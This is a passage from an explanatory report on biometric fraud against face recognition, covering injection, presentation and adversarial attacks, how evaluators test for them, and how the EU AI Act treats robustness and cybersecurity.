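Criminals have several alternatives to computed noise. In a presentation attack, they show the camera a print, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's output with prepared or generated video. A morph blends two faces into one photograph that may match both people, which could let them share a passport. None of these requires the gradient of a recognition network. Kilany and Mahfouz note that attackers often can't get that gradient, because companies rarely publish the inner workings of their models.

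In a recent case described in Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*, police in Spain's Murcia region arrested a man accused of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates. He allegedly used live face-swapping software, injected the video into identity checks and arranged special lighting to imitate the security features of identity documents. A delay in the video exposed his real face. A face swap is meant to show the system a face that should match, so its success depends mainly on whether the system detects that the video is fake.

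Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* reports rapid growth in injection attacks, using figures from iProov, a company that sells identity checks. iProov recorded a 741% rise in injection attacks in a year. Attacks on Apple devices rose by 1,151% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. These percentages may be large because the starting numbers were small, and they count attacks that iProov detected, not frauds that succeeded.

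The article on the Spanish case also reports broader figures from Interpol. Criminals used AI in 55% of the cybercrimes reported in Africa during 2025, and deepfake incidents there rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. These figures include crimes that have nothing to do with face recognition, so they can't give the number of attackers for the calculation above.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using imperceptible, computed noise against a deployed face recognition system. This fits the argument that real attackers rarely compute gradients when a mask, a stolen photograph or face-swapping software will do. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts* describes selfie matching as largely solved, yet fraud continues to rise. If that description is right, the recent growth in fraud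 has little to do with natural matching errors or adversarial examples.

The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks don't happen. A successful impersonation with invisible noise would look like an ordinary login. If the victim complained later, the company might record it as a natural false match, especially if it had kept only the match score. The records that researchers would use to study natural errors could therefore include some attacks, which would create a false link between the two kinds of failure. Researchers should check for injected or altered files before treating an unexplained false match as natural.

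Inconsistent names make incidents harder to count. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond 'deepfake'* that researchers at the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo have published a taxonomy of selfie fraud to give the industry a common language. If companies adopted it and published their totals, outsiders could at least compare the number of attacks that use injected video with the number that use printed photographs or masks.

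The argument about gradients could also become less reassuring. Kim and colleagues computed their pictures using a public network and did not need Amazon's gradients. An attacker who can already inject video could in principle inject an engineered picture too. For now, the simpler methods are more urgent, and detecting injection protects against both them and engineered pictures.

### How evaluators test for errors and attacks

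Evaluators generally measure natural errors and attacks in separate tests. NIST's benchmark for one-to-one matching reports accuracy at a false match rate of one in a million, as Kim and colleagues note. The benchmark uses ordinary pairs of photographs and does not search for the worst possible image. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is a reference document that gives developers a shared vocabulary for attacks and classes adversarial examples as evasion. It is not a test for face recognition products.

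Laboratories test defences against presentation attacks using the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. A related standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3, covers how to evaluate the security of these defences. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes how two firms tested a product from the company Innovatrics against different attacks. One laboratory tested whether the product detected prints, screens and masks. The other firm spent 16 days trying to inject video without access to the source code and, according to the companies, failed to get past the product's check for live faces.

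Injection needs its own tests because an attacker can intervene at several points. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that a speaker at an industry conference identified three: the camera feed, the app or device, and the connection between the app and the remote service. Suppliers don't agree on which of these they are responsible for. A product could pass a test with masks and still accept a fake video that bypassed its camera.

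Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the US Department of Homeland Security is also widening its tests of remote identity checks to include deepfakes and AI-generated documents. These programmes cover the attacks that companies see most often. They are not designed to find the smallest computed change that would reverse a match, so a product could pass them all without anyone knowing its adversarial distance.

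### What the EU AI Act requires

European law makes a similar division. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the robustness requirement in Article 15(4) covers unintentional errors and faults, while the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) covers deliberate attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses. A false non-match caused by poor light would fall under Article 15(4), and an adversarial example under Article 15(5).

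Even if natural errors and adversarial examples had a common cause, a supplier that showed a low error rate on dark or blurred photographs would still need separate evidence about attacks. But proof that the same features cause both failures could help the supplier choose what to test. It might first attack the kinds of photograph that already produce natural errors, then attack sharp, easily recognised faces to check whether the pattern holds.

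Only some face recognition systems count as high-risk. The text of Annex III, in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. It therefore covers a live police watchlist but not a bank's one-to-one selfie check, at least under this heading. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page also gives the less obvious example of software that finds public figures in media archives. The exclusion matters because fraudulent impersonation is mainly a danger in one-to-one checks.

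The duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including biometrics. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate provision covers systems that public authorities will use.

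The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the change. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025. The Act gives no maximum error rate or minimum adversarial distance, so these standards will largely determine what an "appropriate level" means. They could require a supplier to report attack success at the same threshold as its natural error rates, which would make the two much easier to compare across products.

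Nolte and colleagues also point out that the AI Act conflicts with the older EU Cybersecurity Act. The Cybersecurity Act counts both accidental and deliberate events as threats, while the AI Act assigns accidents to robustness. Yet a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as evidence that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the certificate covers it. Unless the standards specify which definition applies, two certified systems may have gone through quite different tests.
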